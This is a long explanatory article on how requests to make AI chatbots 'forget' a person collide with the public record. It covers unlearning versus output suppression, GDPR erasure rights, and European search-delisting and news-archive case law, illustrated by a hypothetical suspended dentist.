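# When a request to make an AI model forget someone conflicts with the public record and other users' interests

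## What does it mean for an AI model to forget someone?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions about people, some of whom don't want them to. A removal request is a person's demand that an AI company stop its model from stating certain information about them. In the European Union, such requests rely on the right to erasure, also called the "right to be forgotten". Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people this right to have their personal data deleted, subject to exceptions. The right grew out of a 2014 judgment about Google's search results.

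Hardly anyone would object to a private person's request that a chatbot not give out their home address. A request is contested when someone else has a serious interest in the information staying available, often because it belongs to the public record. The public record consists of court records, official registers, news archives and other published material that people use to check what happened.

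"Forgetting" is a loose word for what the company would have to do. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) quotes a critic of erasure law who objects to its "outdated metaphors like remembering and forgetting". The company might delete a text, alter a model or filter an answer, and these have different effects on different people.

### The case of Dr M.

In a hypothetical case, a licensing board suspended a dentist, Dr M, in 2012 for billing fraud and reinstated her in 2016. A local newspaper's reports about the suspension remain online, and a chatbot repeats them when someone asks about her. The reports are accurate, and the newspaper published them lawfully. Dr M asks the AI company to stop the chatbot from repeating them.

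The dentist has served her suspension for billing fraud and practises with the board's approval, so she has an interest in the chatbot no longer raising the episode with people who may only have wanted her opening hours. Prospective patients have an interest in knowing whether they can trust her treatment and her billing. The fraud is directly relevant to her billing, though less so with each year that passes without a repeat. If the chatbot leaves it out, patients cannot tell whether her record is clean or the information has been withheld.

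The newspaper wants people to be able to find its accurate reporting. Researchers who study professional discipline want complete records, because leaving out the embarrassing cases would make their counts wrong. A crude removal could make the chatbot refuse to discuss other people who share Dr M.'s name, but an answer that doesn't specify which Dr M. committed the fraud could implicate the wrong dentist. Other people in the story have interests too. If a bookkeeper reported the false invoices, she might want her own name removed, or she might want the record to keep showing that she told the truth.

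The newspaper and the researchers mostly need the report, which stays the same whatever changes are made to a chatbot. Patients and namesakes depend more on the chatbot's answer. How much a removal affects each group therefore depends on where it takes place.

### Where the information sits

Information about Dr M. can sit in at least six places, under the control of different parties.

| Place | Who can change it | What a change there leaves untouched |
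|---|---|---|
| Source page | The newspaper | Copies in training data, and models that developers have already trained |
| Search index | The search engine | The page itself, and everything the AI company holds |
| Training data | The model's developer | Models already trained on it |
| Weights | The developer, and anyone else with a copy of the model | Pages the chatbot can fetch from the web |
| Retrieved pages | The AI company, or a newspaper that shuts out its crawler | The weights |
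| Output filter | The company running the chatbot | All of the above |

It is easier to remove a person from a search engine than from a trained AI model. A search engine keeps an index, which maps words to the pages that contain them. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to remove a person from the index. If a newspaper deletes its page about the person, the index entry lapses once the engine's stored copy expires. The engine can also delist the page, so that searches for the person's name no longer return it, though it stays online and other searches still find it. Neither method works on a trained model.

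It is hard to make a model forget someone because of how models store what they learn. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of training information: the public internet, material from partners, and what users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next word of such text. If the text pairs Dr M.'s name with billing fraud often enough, the model becomes more likely to pair them in its answers. But no single weight holds the information about Dr M., and the same weights help produce sentences about dentistry, grammar and other people.

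It is possible to test whether a particular fact has stuck. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, treats an item of personal data as a triple $(h, p, v)$ of a person, a property and a value, for example Dr M., reason for suspension, billing fraud. The test turns the triple into a sentence, makes rival sentences with false values ("an expired licence"), and computes how improbable each one is under the model:

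$$\mathrm{NLL}(h,v) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Here $w_1, \dots, w_T$ are the sentence's tokens (words or pieces of words), and a lower total means a more probable sentence. A raw total can mislead, since some values are likely for anybody. Staufer therefore scores each value by

$$s(h,v) = \big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v) - \mathrm{NLL}(h,v)\big] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde h \in S(h)}\big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v) - \mathrm{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big].$$

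The first bracket measures how much the person's name raises the probability of the sentence compared with a generic subject $h_0$ such as "this person". The second term subtracts $\alpha$ times the average rise for similar names, so that what the model would predict for anyone with a name like hers does not count as a fact about her. The test counts the fact as learned if the true value scores highest.

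Staufer ran this test on 200 people and 15 models with between 410 million and 70 billion weights. Memorisation rose with a person's presence on the web and with the size of the model. A dentist who appears in a few local reports has little web presence, so the weights may hold little about her. The largest commercial models are probably far bigger than those in the test, however, so this is only a guess about any given chatbot. The company cannot settle the question by searching the training data for her name. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that a model may fail to memorise a text it trained on, and may also produce information that was never in the training data.

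If the story isn't coming from the weights, it is probably coming from retrieval, in which the model fetches web pages or documents while answering. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that someone's details may turn up either because they appeared repeatedly on the public internet or because ChatGPT searched the web for them. Each route has to be blocked separately. According to Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024), OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to gather training material and another, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search function. A newspaper that blocked only GPTBot would keep its reports out of future training runs, but ChatGPT could still find them by search.

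This is why a successful change to the weights would not satisfy Dr M. on its own. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, found that search stores, caches and an AI agent's long-term memory can all retain information or bring it back after a model update. It concludes that evidence that the model has lost a fact does not establish that the deployed system has. Copies of the model may also exist elsewhere, because developers pass models to other firms, which adapt them and pass them on again. Grasshoff and colleagues note that firms typically know nothing about participants more than one step away in that chain.

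### Removal and suppression

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that people tend to confuse: removing the influence of certain training data from the model (removal) and keeping certain content out of its answers (suppression).

The strict way to remove the information is to delete the reports from the training data and train a new model from scratch. This is very expensive, and slow compared with the month or so that the GDPR normally gives a controller to act. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Meta's LLaMA model, whose training ran from December 2022 to February 2023. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative that changes a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain information. Even full retraining doesn't guarantee that the information will stay out of the model's answers, because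 models generalise. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model trained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman might still draw something that looks like him. In Dr M.'s case, the retrained model could also simply fetch the newspaper's reports.

Suppression leaves the information stored in the model. A name block stops a chatbot from answering whenever a listed name appears in the question or the answer. A targeted block withholds only one detail about a person. A company can also train a model to refuse. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* describes models that decline certain requests for data about individuals even when the data are public. Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler method, putting a list of approved removal requests into ChatGPT's instructions. They then asked about a meeting between two people that it had described earlier. ChatGPT declined and explained that an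 approved request covered their relationship, so the user could infer that there was something to look for.

People can sometimes get around suppression, but it has one clear advantage for Dr M. A filter on the finished answer catches the story whether it came from the weights or from the web, while unlearning changes only the weights. OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes removing certain personal information "from ChatGPT responses" and contains no promise about the underlying model.

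### What the right to erasure requires

Whether Dr M. can insist on any of this depends on the text of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. Under Article 17(1) the controller must erase a person's data without undue delay if any one of six grounds applies:

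- it no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or used them;
- the person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis;
- the person objects under Article 21, and no overriding legitimate grounds exist (an objection to direct marketing needs no such weighing);
- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- another law requires it to erase them;
- it collected the data in offering an online service to a child.

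Dr M. never gave the AI company her consent, so she can't withdraw it. She could argue that nobody still needs a report from 2012, or that the company had no right to use it. Her most promising route is probably the objection.

Article 21 of Regulation (EU) 2016/679 lets a person object to the processing of their personal data, on grounds relating to their particular situation, when the controller's legal basis is a public task or its own "legitimate interests". AI companies often rely on legitimate interests for training, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), although lawyers have disputed whether they may. Dr M. has to explain her situation when she objects, but the company must then stop processing her data unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, rights and freedoms, or needs the data for legal claims.

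Article 17(3) then limits the right to erasure, which does not apply to the extent that processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information; for a legal obligation or public task; for public health; for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research or statistics; or for legal claims. The newspaper easily fits the first exception. Patients can appeal to it too, since it covers information as well as expression. The public health exception might cover a dentist's clinical failings, but would less easily cover her invoices. The archiving and research exception protects researchers only in so far as erasure is likely to "render impossible or seriously impair" the aims of their work. Removing one answer about one dentist would hardly do that, but thousands of similar removals might.

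Namesakes are not on the list, and neither is the bookkeeper, though she has an erasure right of her own. Their interests can count only in the general weighing or through the care the company takes in carrying out the removal.

It is also unsettled how far Article 17 applies to a model. Staufer describes a split among regulators. The Hamburg and Danish data protection authorities contended that weights hold statistical relationships between tokens and do not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took the view that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". If the Hamburg and Danish authorities are right, Dr M. could still complain about the chatbot's answers but would have no claim on the weights. Even those who accept that weights can contain personal data disagree about the remedy.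 Grasshoff and colleagues cite legal scholars who think a person can demand full retraining. They also cite guidance from CNIL, the French regulator, that a company may in principle refuse because of the cost.

The law may change. In October 2026, EU member states agreed a negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR. According to KIberblick, their text would expressly allow companies to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, and would apply the Article 21 right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. A company that found especially sensitive data, such as health data, in its training material would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, suppress them in the model's outputs. A suspension for billing fraud is not in that category. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments kept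 the existing definition of personal data, so the amendments would not settle the argument about weights. They are not yet law, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its own position until February 2027.

### Deleting one's own chats

Zhang and colleagues distinguish what users type into a chatbot from the personal data inside the model, and companies provide separate tools for the two. For chats, OpenAI gives ChatGPT users memory controls, temporary chats and account deletion. Deleting a chat history rarely affects anyone else, because the user supplied the material and strangers were not relying on it to check, for example, a dentist's record.

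Dr M. may never have used the chatbot. OpenAI accepts removal requests from people without an account, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* reports a finding that the company had not given all individuals an easily accessible and effective way to access, correct and delete their information. If she does have an account, deleting it will not stop the chatbot from telling her patients about what happened in 2012.

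## How have courts weighed privacy against access in search results?

The law would be much more settled if Dr M. made her request to a search engine instead of an AI company. Since 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has ruled in four main cases on delisting links from searches for a person's name. The CJEU usually answers questions about EU law from a national court, which then uses the answers to decide the dispute. The four rulings build up a balancing test, a case-by-case weighing of the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public's interest in the information.

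### An auction notice from 1998

In January and March 1998, the Catalan daily *La Vanguardia* carried a notice of a property auction to recover social security debts. It named Mario Costeja González. Twelve years later, a Google search for his name still returned the two pages, although the debt proceedings had ended long before. He complained to the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, asking that the newspaper remove or alter the pages and that Google stop linking to them.

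The authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper because the Ministry of Labour had ordered the notice to attract as many bidders as possible. It upheld his complaint against Google, which challenged the decision in court.

In *Case C-131/12* (2014), better known as *Google Spain*, the CJEU held that a search engine is a controller in its own right because it decides why and how it collects, stores and ranks what it finds. The judges rejected Google's argument that it only pointed to pages other people had written, although the Advocate General, who advises them before they rule, had largely agreed with it. They also saw a separate harm in search itself, because searching a name gives any user a structured overview of what the internet holds about a person, which would otherwise be very hard to assemble. The link can therefore intrude more than the page does. The publisher may also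 be covered by a legal exemption for journalism, which the judges thought would not cover the search engine. So a person can go straight to the search engine, and can win even if the page is lawful and stays online.

The page doesn't have to be false, either. The judges reasoned that a search engine can process accurate data lawfully at first but lose the right to do so over time if the data become inadequate, irrelevant or excessive for its purposes. The person doesn't need to show that the link has harmed them.

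According to Margoni (2014), in *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*, the person's rights override, as a rule, both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information by searching that person's name. The exception is when the person's role in public life gives the public a stronger claim. The judges saw no obvious reason why the public would need a sixteen-year-old notice about Costeja's debts, but they left the final decision to the Spanish court.

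This approach was lopsided. The judges described the person as having fundamental rights but internet users as having an "interest", and they never mentioned the EU Charter's guarantee of freedom of expression and information in their reasoning.

### Sensitive facts and old prosecutions

The CJEU put that guarantee into the balance five years later, in a case about much more sensitive material. Four people had asked Google to delist pages, Google had refused, and the French regulator, CNIL, had declined to intervene:

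- GC wanted to remove a satirical photomontage that alleged an affair between her and the mayor she had worked for.
- AF wanted to remove an article about the suicide of a member of the Church of Scientology. It named him as the church's public relations officer, a job he had since left.
- BH wanted to remove reports of a 1995 investigation into the funding of a political party. The case against him had ended in 2010 without a trial, but most of the articles predated that.
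- ED wanted to remove court reports of his seven-year sentence for sexually assaulting children.

EU data protection law largely forbids processing data about matters such as health, religion, political opinions and sex life, and it restricts processing data about crimes. Read literally, this would make search engines illegal, since none can check every page for such data before indexing it. The CJEU avoided that result in *GC and Others* (Case C-136/17, 2019) by holding that the restrictions apply to search engines only once someone asks for a delisting. The search engine must then grant the request in principle, but it can refuse if the person has plainly made the information public themselves, or if the link is strictly necessary to protect other users' freedom of information.

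"Strictly necessary" is a higher bar than the ordinary balance. When a page describes an earlier stage of criminal proceedings, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports, the judges said to consider the seriousness of the offence, the progress and outcome of the case, the time that has passed, the person's public role and past conduct, the public's interest at the time of the request, the content and form of the publication, and its effects on the person. A report of an investigation counts as data about an offence whether or not the offence was ever proved.

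The most original part of the ruling requires a search engine that keeps links under this test to arrange the results so that the overall picture reflects the current legal position, with pages about the latest outcome first. It must do this no later than when the person makes a request. Google could then have kept the 1995 articles about BH, but someone searching for his name would have seen first that the case against him had ended. This is a middle option between keeping a link as it is and removing it, and readers lose no information. However, it only works if someone has published the outcome, which newspapers don't always do when a case collapses.

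### How far delisting reaches

On the same day, the CJEU ruled on the geographic scope of delisting. In 2015 CNIL had ordered Google to apply French delistings to every version of its search engine worldwide. Google was removing the links only from its European versions, so anyone in Paris could get around a delisting by going to google.com. Google later offered to block the results for users whose IP address placed them in the requester's country. CNIL considered this inadequate and fined Google €100,000.

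In *Google v CNIL* (Case C-507/17, 2019), the CJEU sided with Google, ruling that EU law does not require search engines to delist links worldwide. The court accepted that worldwide delisting would protect people most fully, since a link visible abroad can still harm someone at home. But many countries have no right to delisting or balance privacy and access differently, and the court found nothing in EU law to show that legislators had meant to impose their own balance on the rest of the world. Google still had to delist links across all EU member states and prevent, or at least seriously discourage, users there from reaching them through non-EU versions of its search engine.

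Under the ruling, EU law neither requires nor prohibits worldwide delisting, so a national regulator or court may still order it after weighing privacy against access to information by its own standards. The commentary *Google v. CNIL*, in the journal *European Papers*, argues that the judgment lends some legitimacy to a global right to delisting. The judges also observed that the public's interest in information may vary from one member state to another, which is hard to reconcile with a single delisting for the whole EU.

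### Who has to prove that a page is wrong

The first three cases mostly concerned pages that were true, or had been true at the time. In the fourth, the requesters said the pages were false. TU ran a group of investment companies, and RE, his partner, had held a position in one of them. In 2015, a website published three articles criticising the group's investment model, one of which included photographs of the couple in luxury cars and a helicopter. The couple told Google that the claims were wrong and that the site had a reputation for publishing damaging stories and then offering to delete them for money. Google replied that it could not tell whether the articles were true.

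Under the CJEU's ruling in *TU and RE v Google* (Case C-460/20, 2022), a person who asks for a page to be delisted must show that the information on it is manifestly inaccurate, or that a part which is not minor in relation to the whole is. They need only provide evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and they don't need a court ruling against the publisher. The search engine doesn't have to investigate or hold a hearing between the person and the publisher. If the evidence is relevant and sufficient, it must delist the page, because freedom of information does not extend to keeping a substantially false page in the results for someone's name. If the evidence doesn't make the inaccuracy obvious, the search engine may refuse, and the person can then go to a regulator or a court.

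A dispute about the facts can take years. The judges also held that, in the meantime, a search engine that learns of legal or administrative proceedings over a page's accuracy must add a warning about them to its search results. Like the reordering duty in *GC and Others*, this gives the user more information instead of less.

The photographs had to be weighed separately because Google displayed them as thumbnails in its image search, where a user sees the helicopter without the article that explains why it matters. The judges held that a search engine must assess how much the public can learn from the picture and any text shown directly beside it, apart from the original article.

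A Google spokesperson told Euronews (2022) that the links and thumbnails no longer appeared in its results and that the content had been offline for a long time. The case continued, and in 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered Google to remove the thumbnails but rejected the claim over the articles, because TU and RE had not shown Google that the articles were manifestly inaccurate. They had lawyers and took their case to the highest courts, but still did not meet a burden of proof that the CJEU had described as light.

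### Why the remedy is narrow

All four rulings concern what a user sees after typing a name. If Google delisted the reports about Dr M., a search for her name would no longer find them, but a search for "dentist", "billing fraud" and the town still would. So would a search for the bookkeeper's name, if the reports mention her. The reports would stay on the newspaper's website and in Google's index.

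The remedy's narrowness follows from the reasoning in *Google Spain*. If the harm comes from the profile that a name search assembles, removing the page from the results for that name is enough to address it, and other readers can still use the page. A separate line of cases on news archives deals with whether a person can also have the page itself changed.

Delisting also has geographic limits, so someone searching from Brazil still sees the original results. According to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, the company removes a link from all its European results and uses location signals to block it on other versions of Google for users in the requester's country.

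But delisting restricts access most for the people with the most immediate use for the reports, because it alters the results of searches for a person's name. A patient choosing a dentist searches that way. A researcher counting disciplinary cases would barely notice the change, since they search by subject or work from a register.

### The regulators' list of factors

Search engines needed something more practical than the rulings, and the national regulators provided it. Their guidance now takes the form of the European Data Protection Board's rules for search engines, the EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020). It keeps the factors that its predecessor had drawn up in 2014. A request is stronger if:

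- the person plays no role in public life;
- the information concerns their private life and not their work;
- a court has found the content to be hate speech, defamation or a similar offence against them;
- the page presents as fact something that is inaccurate;
- the information is about a relatively minor offence long ago and causes the person harm.

The criteria in the 2014 guidance, none of which settles a case on its own, also included whether the person was a child at the time, whether the page exposed them to risks such as stalking, whether they had published the material themselves and whether the publisher had a legal duty to publish it.

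The EDPB ties these factors to the grounds for erasure in Article 17. Some requests hardly need any weighing. If the law required an official notice to stay online for a fixed number of years and it is still there afterwards, the search engine no longer needs the data. The same goes for a company page that still lists a former employee's contact details. In most contested cases, the person will object under Article 21. Under the previous directive, they had to show compelling grounds, but under the GDPR they only have to explain, for example, that the link is hurting their job applications.

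The EDPB reads the exception for archiving and research narrowly. A search engine can rely on it only for its own research aims, which rarely depend on a result appearing under someone's name. The needs of researchers who use the search engine still count, but as part of the general balancing of privacy against access.

Some of these factors would favor Dr M., since she isn't a public figure and the episode is old. Others would count against her, because the reports are accurate, they concern her work, and billing fraud is not obviously minor. The list doesn't weight the factors, so decided cases are needed to show which tend to prevail.

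### Two convicted businessmen

The clearest comparison comes from *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (2018), in which a High Court judge in London decided two similar claims in a single judgment. The claimants were businessmen, whom the court kept anonymous, with convictions from around the turn of the century. Both convictions were "spent", which under English law means that a set period has passed and the offender generally no longer has to disclose them. Both men asked Google to delist reports of their crimes, and Google refused for most of the links. The United Kingdom was then still in the EU, and Mr Justice Warby worked through the regulators' 2014 factors for each man.

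| | NT1 | NT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Conspiracy to account falsely | Conspiracy to intercept communications |
| Plea | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Sentence | Four years in prison | Six months in prison |
| Attitude since | No remorse; misled the public and the court | Open about his guilt; genuine remorse |
| Current work | Still in business, where his honesty matters | A quite different field |
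| Result | Claim failed | Delisting, but no damages |

Both men's convictions were spent, which counted in their favour but did not decide either case. Mr Justice Warby found that the information about NT1 was still useful because his crime involved business dishonesty, he was still in business, and people who might deal with him had reason to know about it. The judge also observed that delisting wouldn't erase the record but would make it much harder to find.

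The judge saw no need to warn people about NT2. The law firm Wiggin notes his finding that there was no evidence of any risk that NT2 would repeat the offence, and that the old offence had little if any relevance to his suitability for his present business. One newspaper report about NT2 was also inaccurate, which alone required Google to remove the link to it. NT2 received no damages because Google had taken reasonable care to comply with the law.

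The two offences differed in gravity, and a four-year sentence counts for more than a six-month one, but much of the judgment depends on what each man had done since. Warby heard both men give evidence and could judge whether their remorse was real, which a search company can't do from a few paragraphs in a web form.

### The surgeon on the blacklist

A Dutch case comes closest to Dr M.'s. After an operation in 2014, a patient complained about the organisation and aftercare at a plastic surgeon's private clinic. In 2016 the central medical disciplinary board gave the surgeon a four-month conditional suspension with two years' probation, but did not doubt her competence. A private campaign group for victims of medical errors then listed her on its website, a "blacklist" of doctors, with her photograph and the full text of the ruling.

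In 2017 she asked Google to delist four links. Google refused, and so did the Dutch data protection authority, which considered the information still relevant because she was on probation. She complained that anyone who looked her up saw the word "blacklist" among the first results and would conclude that they should avoid her. She did not object to people learning about the sanction.

The Amsterdam District Court agreed with her in July 2018. Dutch News' *Doctor given formal reprimand wins right to be 'forgotten' by Google* (2019) gives the main reasons: the list was unofficial, it could suggest that she was unfit to treat patients, which the board had not found, and patients could check the official register of health professionals, which the judge thought simple to use. UK Human Rights Blog's *Doctor's right to be forgotten* (2019) reports her lawyer's prediction that Google would have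 to take down thousands of pages as a result. Both accounts date from January 2019, when she was winning, and are now out of date.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the decision in June 2020. It found the information recent, factual and solely about her professional conduct. A reader could see that the sanction dated from 2016 and that the probation had ended. The official register was no substitute, because few people consulted it and the rulings published there left out the doctors' names. The court also found that an average internet user would realise that a campaign group, and not the government, had drawn up the list, and that the surgeon could sue the group if she thought the label unlawful. She thought suing was pointless because earlier lawsuits by doctors had only led the site to publish more about them, but the court held that she had to bear that risk.

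The interests of the surgeon's patients decided the case. She was prominent in the public debate about breast implants, sold food supplements through her website and offered some controversial treatments, often to people who by her own account had few other options. The court thought it especially important for these patients to have easy access to information about her.

The Dutch Supreme Court dismissed the surgeon's final appeal in February 2022. It did not decide whether a disciplinary sanction counts as criminal data, which would bring in the "strictly necessary" test, because the appeal court had said it would reach the same result under that test. The surgeon also had to pay Google's legal costs at fixed rates, about €7,300 over the three courts. The Supreme Court held that awarding costs on this modest scale does not deprive people of an effective remedy, though the sum might still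 make someone hesitate to challenge a refusal.

These cases depended mostly on whether someone searching for the name today might have a decision to make that the old facts bear on. The surgeon and NT1 lost largely because someone might, and NT2 won for the opposite reason. This test counts against Dr M., who still practises and still sends out bills. Her best argument is the time that has passed. The Dutch register showed a sanction until five years after the probation ended, and the appeal court relied on this to call the information current. Under a similar rule, Dr M.'s suspension, which ended in 2016, would have dropped off the register in 2021, so the court's reasoning would now help her.

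### What Google grants and refuses

Very few delisting requests reach a judge. By 16 February 2025, Google had received 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 web addresses. It had delisted 3,028,798 addresses, or 51.3% of those it had decided on, which excludes requests that were pending or needed more information. In February 2018, Fortune (2018) reported 655,000 requests covering almost 2.5 million links, with a removal rate of 43.4%, so Google must have delisted more than half of the addresses it decided on after that.

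Demand is uneven and in some places still growing fast. Polskie Radio reports that people in Poland made nearly 24,200 requests in 2025, up from roughly 13,800 the year before, and that companies are increasingly using the procedure. Google approves about half of the Polish requests.

Google has also sorted requesters into types since January 2016:

| Requester | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Private individuals | 1,232,212 | 90.7% |
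| Minors | 53,368 | 3.9% |
| Companies and other corporate bodies | 24,506 | 1.8% |
| Politicians and government officials | 24,034 | 1.8% |
| Others | 24,714 | 1.8% |

Google made these classifications itself, and its "private individual" category covers both convicted fraudsters and victims of stalking. About 1% of requesters account for roughly 20% of the web addresses.

Most of these requests are unlike the court cases. The ten websites from which Google has delisted the most pages include social networks, telephone directories and Swedish people-search services, but no newspapers. The Swedish service mrkoll.se leads with 57,541 delisted pages. There is seldom a public interest in finding someone's birthday or home address, so the overall approval rate is a poor measure of how Google handles contested requests.

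Google's published, anonymised examples show how it has decided individual requests. It delisted 12 pages about banned nationalist lyrics on the invitation to a fraternity event, because the person concerned had been a student at the time and was not politically active. It kept all 11 pages about a Bulgarian politician's allegedly illegal professional practice, even though some mentioned his sexual orientation, which he had disclosed in a book. It also kept four news articles that a man asked it to remove after a court sentenced him to seven years in 2006 for raping and abusing a relative and two other minors. These outcomes fit the regulators' factors, though Google chose which examples to publish.

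ITPro's *Google receives 2.4 million right to be forgotten requests* describes Google's own study of the first three years of requests (the 2.4 million are links, not requests). The study found two dominant categories. One was personal information on social media and directory sites, and the other was legal history and professional information in news reports and on government pages. Dr M.'s request would belong to the second. Politicians and officials had asked Google to remove 33,937 links.

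*The Right to Be Forgotten in the Media* (2016), an independent study by Minhui Xue and colleagues, analysed 283 delisted pages from British media outlets, some of which publish lists of their delisted pages. The main subjects were violent crime, road accidents, drugs, murder, prostitution, financial misconduct and sexual assault. Because the sample depends on what the outlets chose to disclose, it can't show how common each subject is, but it does show that delisting affects serious news as well as trivia.

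The same study showed that a narrow remedy can reveal who requested it. A delisted page disappears only from searches for one name, so anyone can search for each name in an article and see which search fails to return the page. The researchers worked out the likely requester for 80 of the 283 pages this way and also discovered two delistings that nobody had made public.

### Delisting stories about delisting

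Google's policy is to notify a website's owner when it delists one of their pages, and news organisations' use of these notices has led to a circular dispute. An editor who gets a notice may treat the removal as news and publish a new article that repeats the old facts. The new article then appears in search results for the requester's name.

In 2015 the UK's Information Commissioner considered a case in which Google had delisted reports of a person's minor offence from about ten years earlier. News sites wrote about the delisting and described the offence again. Google refused to remove nine links to the new articles, arguing that they were part of a current debate of public importance. The Commissioner accepted that the debate was newsworthy and that people should be able to find the articles, but not by searching for that person's name, and ordered Google to delist them from those searches.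 The order applies the reasoning of *Google Spain* again, and it works because the remedy is so narrow. Readers interested in delisting can still find the articles by searching for "right to be forgotten".

Articles about a delisting can themselves be delisted, as happened repeatedly with coverage of Thomas Goolnik. His name appeared in a 2002 *New York Times* report about companies that the US government accused of selling unusable web addresses. In 2014 the *Times* wrote that Google had delisted this report in Europe, and the American technology site Techdirt picked up the story. Google then delisted Techdirt's article for searches on Goolnik's name. Techdirt wrote about that too, and Google delisted the new article as well. For the requester, each article repeats an old accusation, but Techdirt is reporting a new event each time, and it loses part of its audience for current reporting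 when a search for the person's name doesn't show its articles.

Google has since made the notices less informative. Its *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* says Google no longer shares any personal data about the requester with the website, citing developments in European law. In 2020 Sweden's regulator had fined Google partly over the notices, which allowed publishers to put a delisted page back under a new address.

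Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has given a different answer from the British one. Costeja, whose auction notice began this line of cases, later asked for the delisting of commentary on his own case that mentioned his debts. The AEPD had sided with him in 2010 but refused this request in 2015. His case had made legal history by then, and the authority found that the public had an interest in reading about it under his name.

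## When may a news archive or historical record be altered?

Costeja won against Google, but *La Vanguardia* never had to change its auction notice. If Dr M. asked the local newspaper to remove her name from its reports, she would be asking for more than a delisting, because the name would be gone for every reader, however they had found the page.

Most of the leading decisions on such requests come from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU and its courts. It hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, including reputation, under Article 8 and freedom of expression under Article 10. The judges check whether the national courts weighed the two rights properly, without retrying the original dispute, and they need strong reasons to overrule a court that did. A finding of "no violation"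 therefore means that a country's courts were allowed to decide as they did, and another country's courts might be allowed to decide the opposite.

### Why the archive usually wins

In 1993 a German court sentenced two half-brothers to life in prison for murdering a popular actor. As their release approached, they sued to make media outlets remove their names from old reports in online archives. The Hamburg courts agreed, reasoning that removing the names would omit only a detail and would not falsify history. Germany's Federal Court of Justice disagreed, and the brothers complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

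In *M.L. and W.W. v. Germany* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation. The judges said a publisher and a search engine may have different obligations when they receive the same request, because publishing is generally at the heart of what freedom of expression protects, while a search engine mainly helps people find whatever is available about someone and build a profile of them. Publishers aren't immune, however. The judges accepted that search engines amplify the intrusion, but said it began with the decision to publish the names and keep them online.

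They also agreed with the German court that the public has an interest in researching past events as well as following current ones, and they worried about a chilling effect on the press. *Der Spiegel*'s online archive held about a million documents and grew by some 1,500 a week. The brothers replied that they wanted checks only when someone asked, but an editor would still have to weigh all the interests for each request. A newspaper might prefer to archive less or to leave names out of new reports. This is a prediction, though a small local paper without a legal department would have an obvious reason to do this.

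The brothers had weakened their own case in 2004 by sending documents to the press and inviting coverage while they sought a retrial. The archives marked the reports as old and kept some behind a paywall. The brothers also had not mentioned any attempt to get search engines to make the reports harder to find, which would have restricted the press less.

### Keeping the page but limiting how people find it

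A publisher can also leave an article as it is but make it harder to find, usually by adding a "noindex" tag, an instruction to search engines not to show the page in their results. The European Court of Human Rights calls this de-indexing, to distinguish it from delisting by the search engine.

*Biancardi v. Italy* (2021), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned a March 2008 article in an online newspaper about a fight and a stabbing in a restaurant. In September 2010 the restaurant's owner asked the editor, Alessandro Biancardi, to take it down. Biancardi de-indexed it only in May 2011, during the resulting lawsuit. The Italian courts ordered him to pay €5,000 each to the owner and the restaurant, and the European Court found no violation. The judges considered how long the article had stayed easily accessible, how sensitive the information was and how severe the penalty was. They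 stressed that nobody had required Biancardi to delete the article or remove the names.

The criminal case against the restaurant owner was still pending when Italy's highest court ruled against Biancardi in 2016, so treating the article as old news is odd. The judges answered that he had never updated it. Monti (2021), in *The European Court of Human Rights and the right to erase history*, objects that the ruling extends the right to be forgotten from search engines to publishers. The title's word "erase" overstates the ruling's effect, since Biancardi could keep the article on his site. But de-indexing can make an article harder to find than delisting does. An ordinary noindex tag hides the page from every search, including one by a researcher studying restaurant violence in the area, while Google's delisting affects only searches for the person's name.

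Germany's highest court pointed to a more precise remedy in a case about another murder. In 1981 a man shot two people dead on a yacht. *Der Spiegel* made its three articles about the case free to read online in 1999. The man left prison in 2002 and in 2009 learned of the online articles, which appeared among the top results for his name. The Federal Court of Justice rejected his claim, as it had rejected the brothers'.

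The Federal Constitutional Court's *Right to be forgotten I* (2019) overturned that decision and sent the case back. The judges described the possibility of being forgotten as "part of the temporal dimension of freedom", because people can only start again if some matters can stay in the past. They said no one has a right to delete everything about themselves or to filter the public record to match their self-image. A court must instead consider how the publisher could shield the person, especially from searches for their name. According to the court's press release, *Domestic fundamental rights remain the primary standard of review* (2019), online press archives may have to protect people against "indefinite dissemination via search engines".

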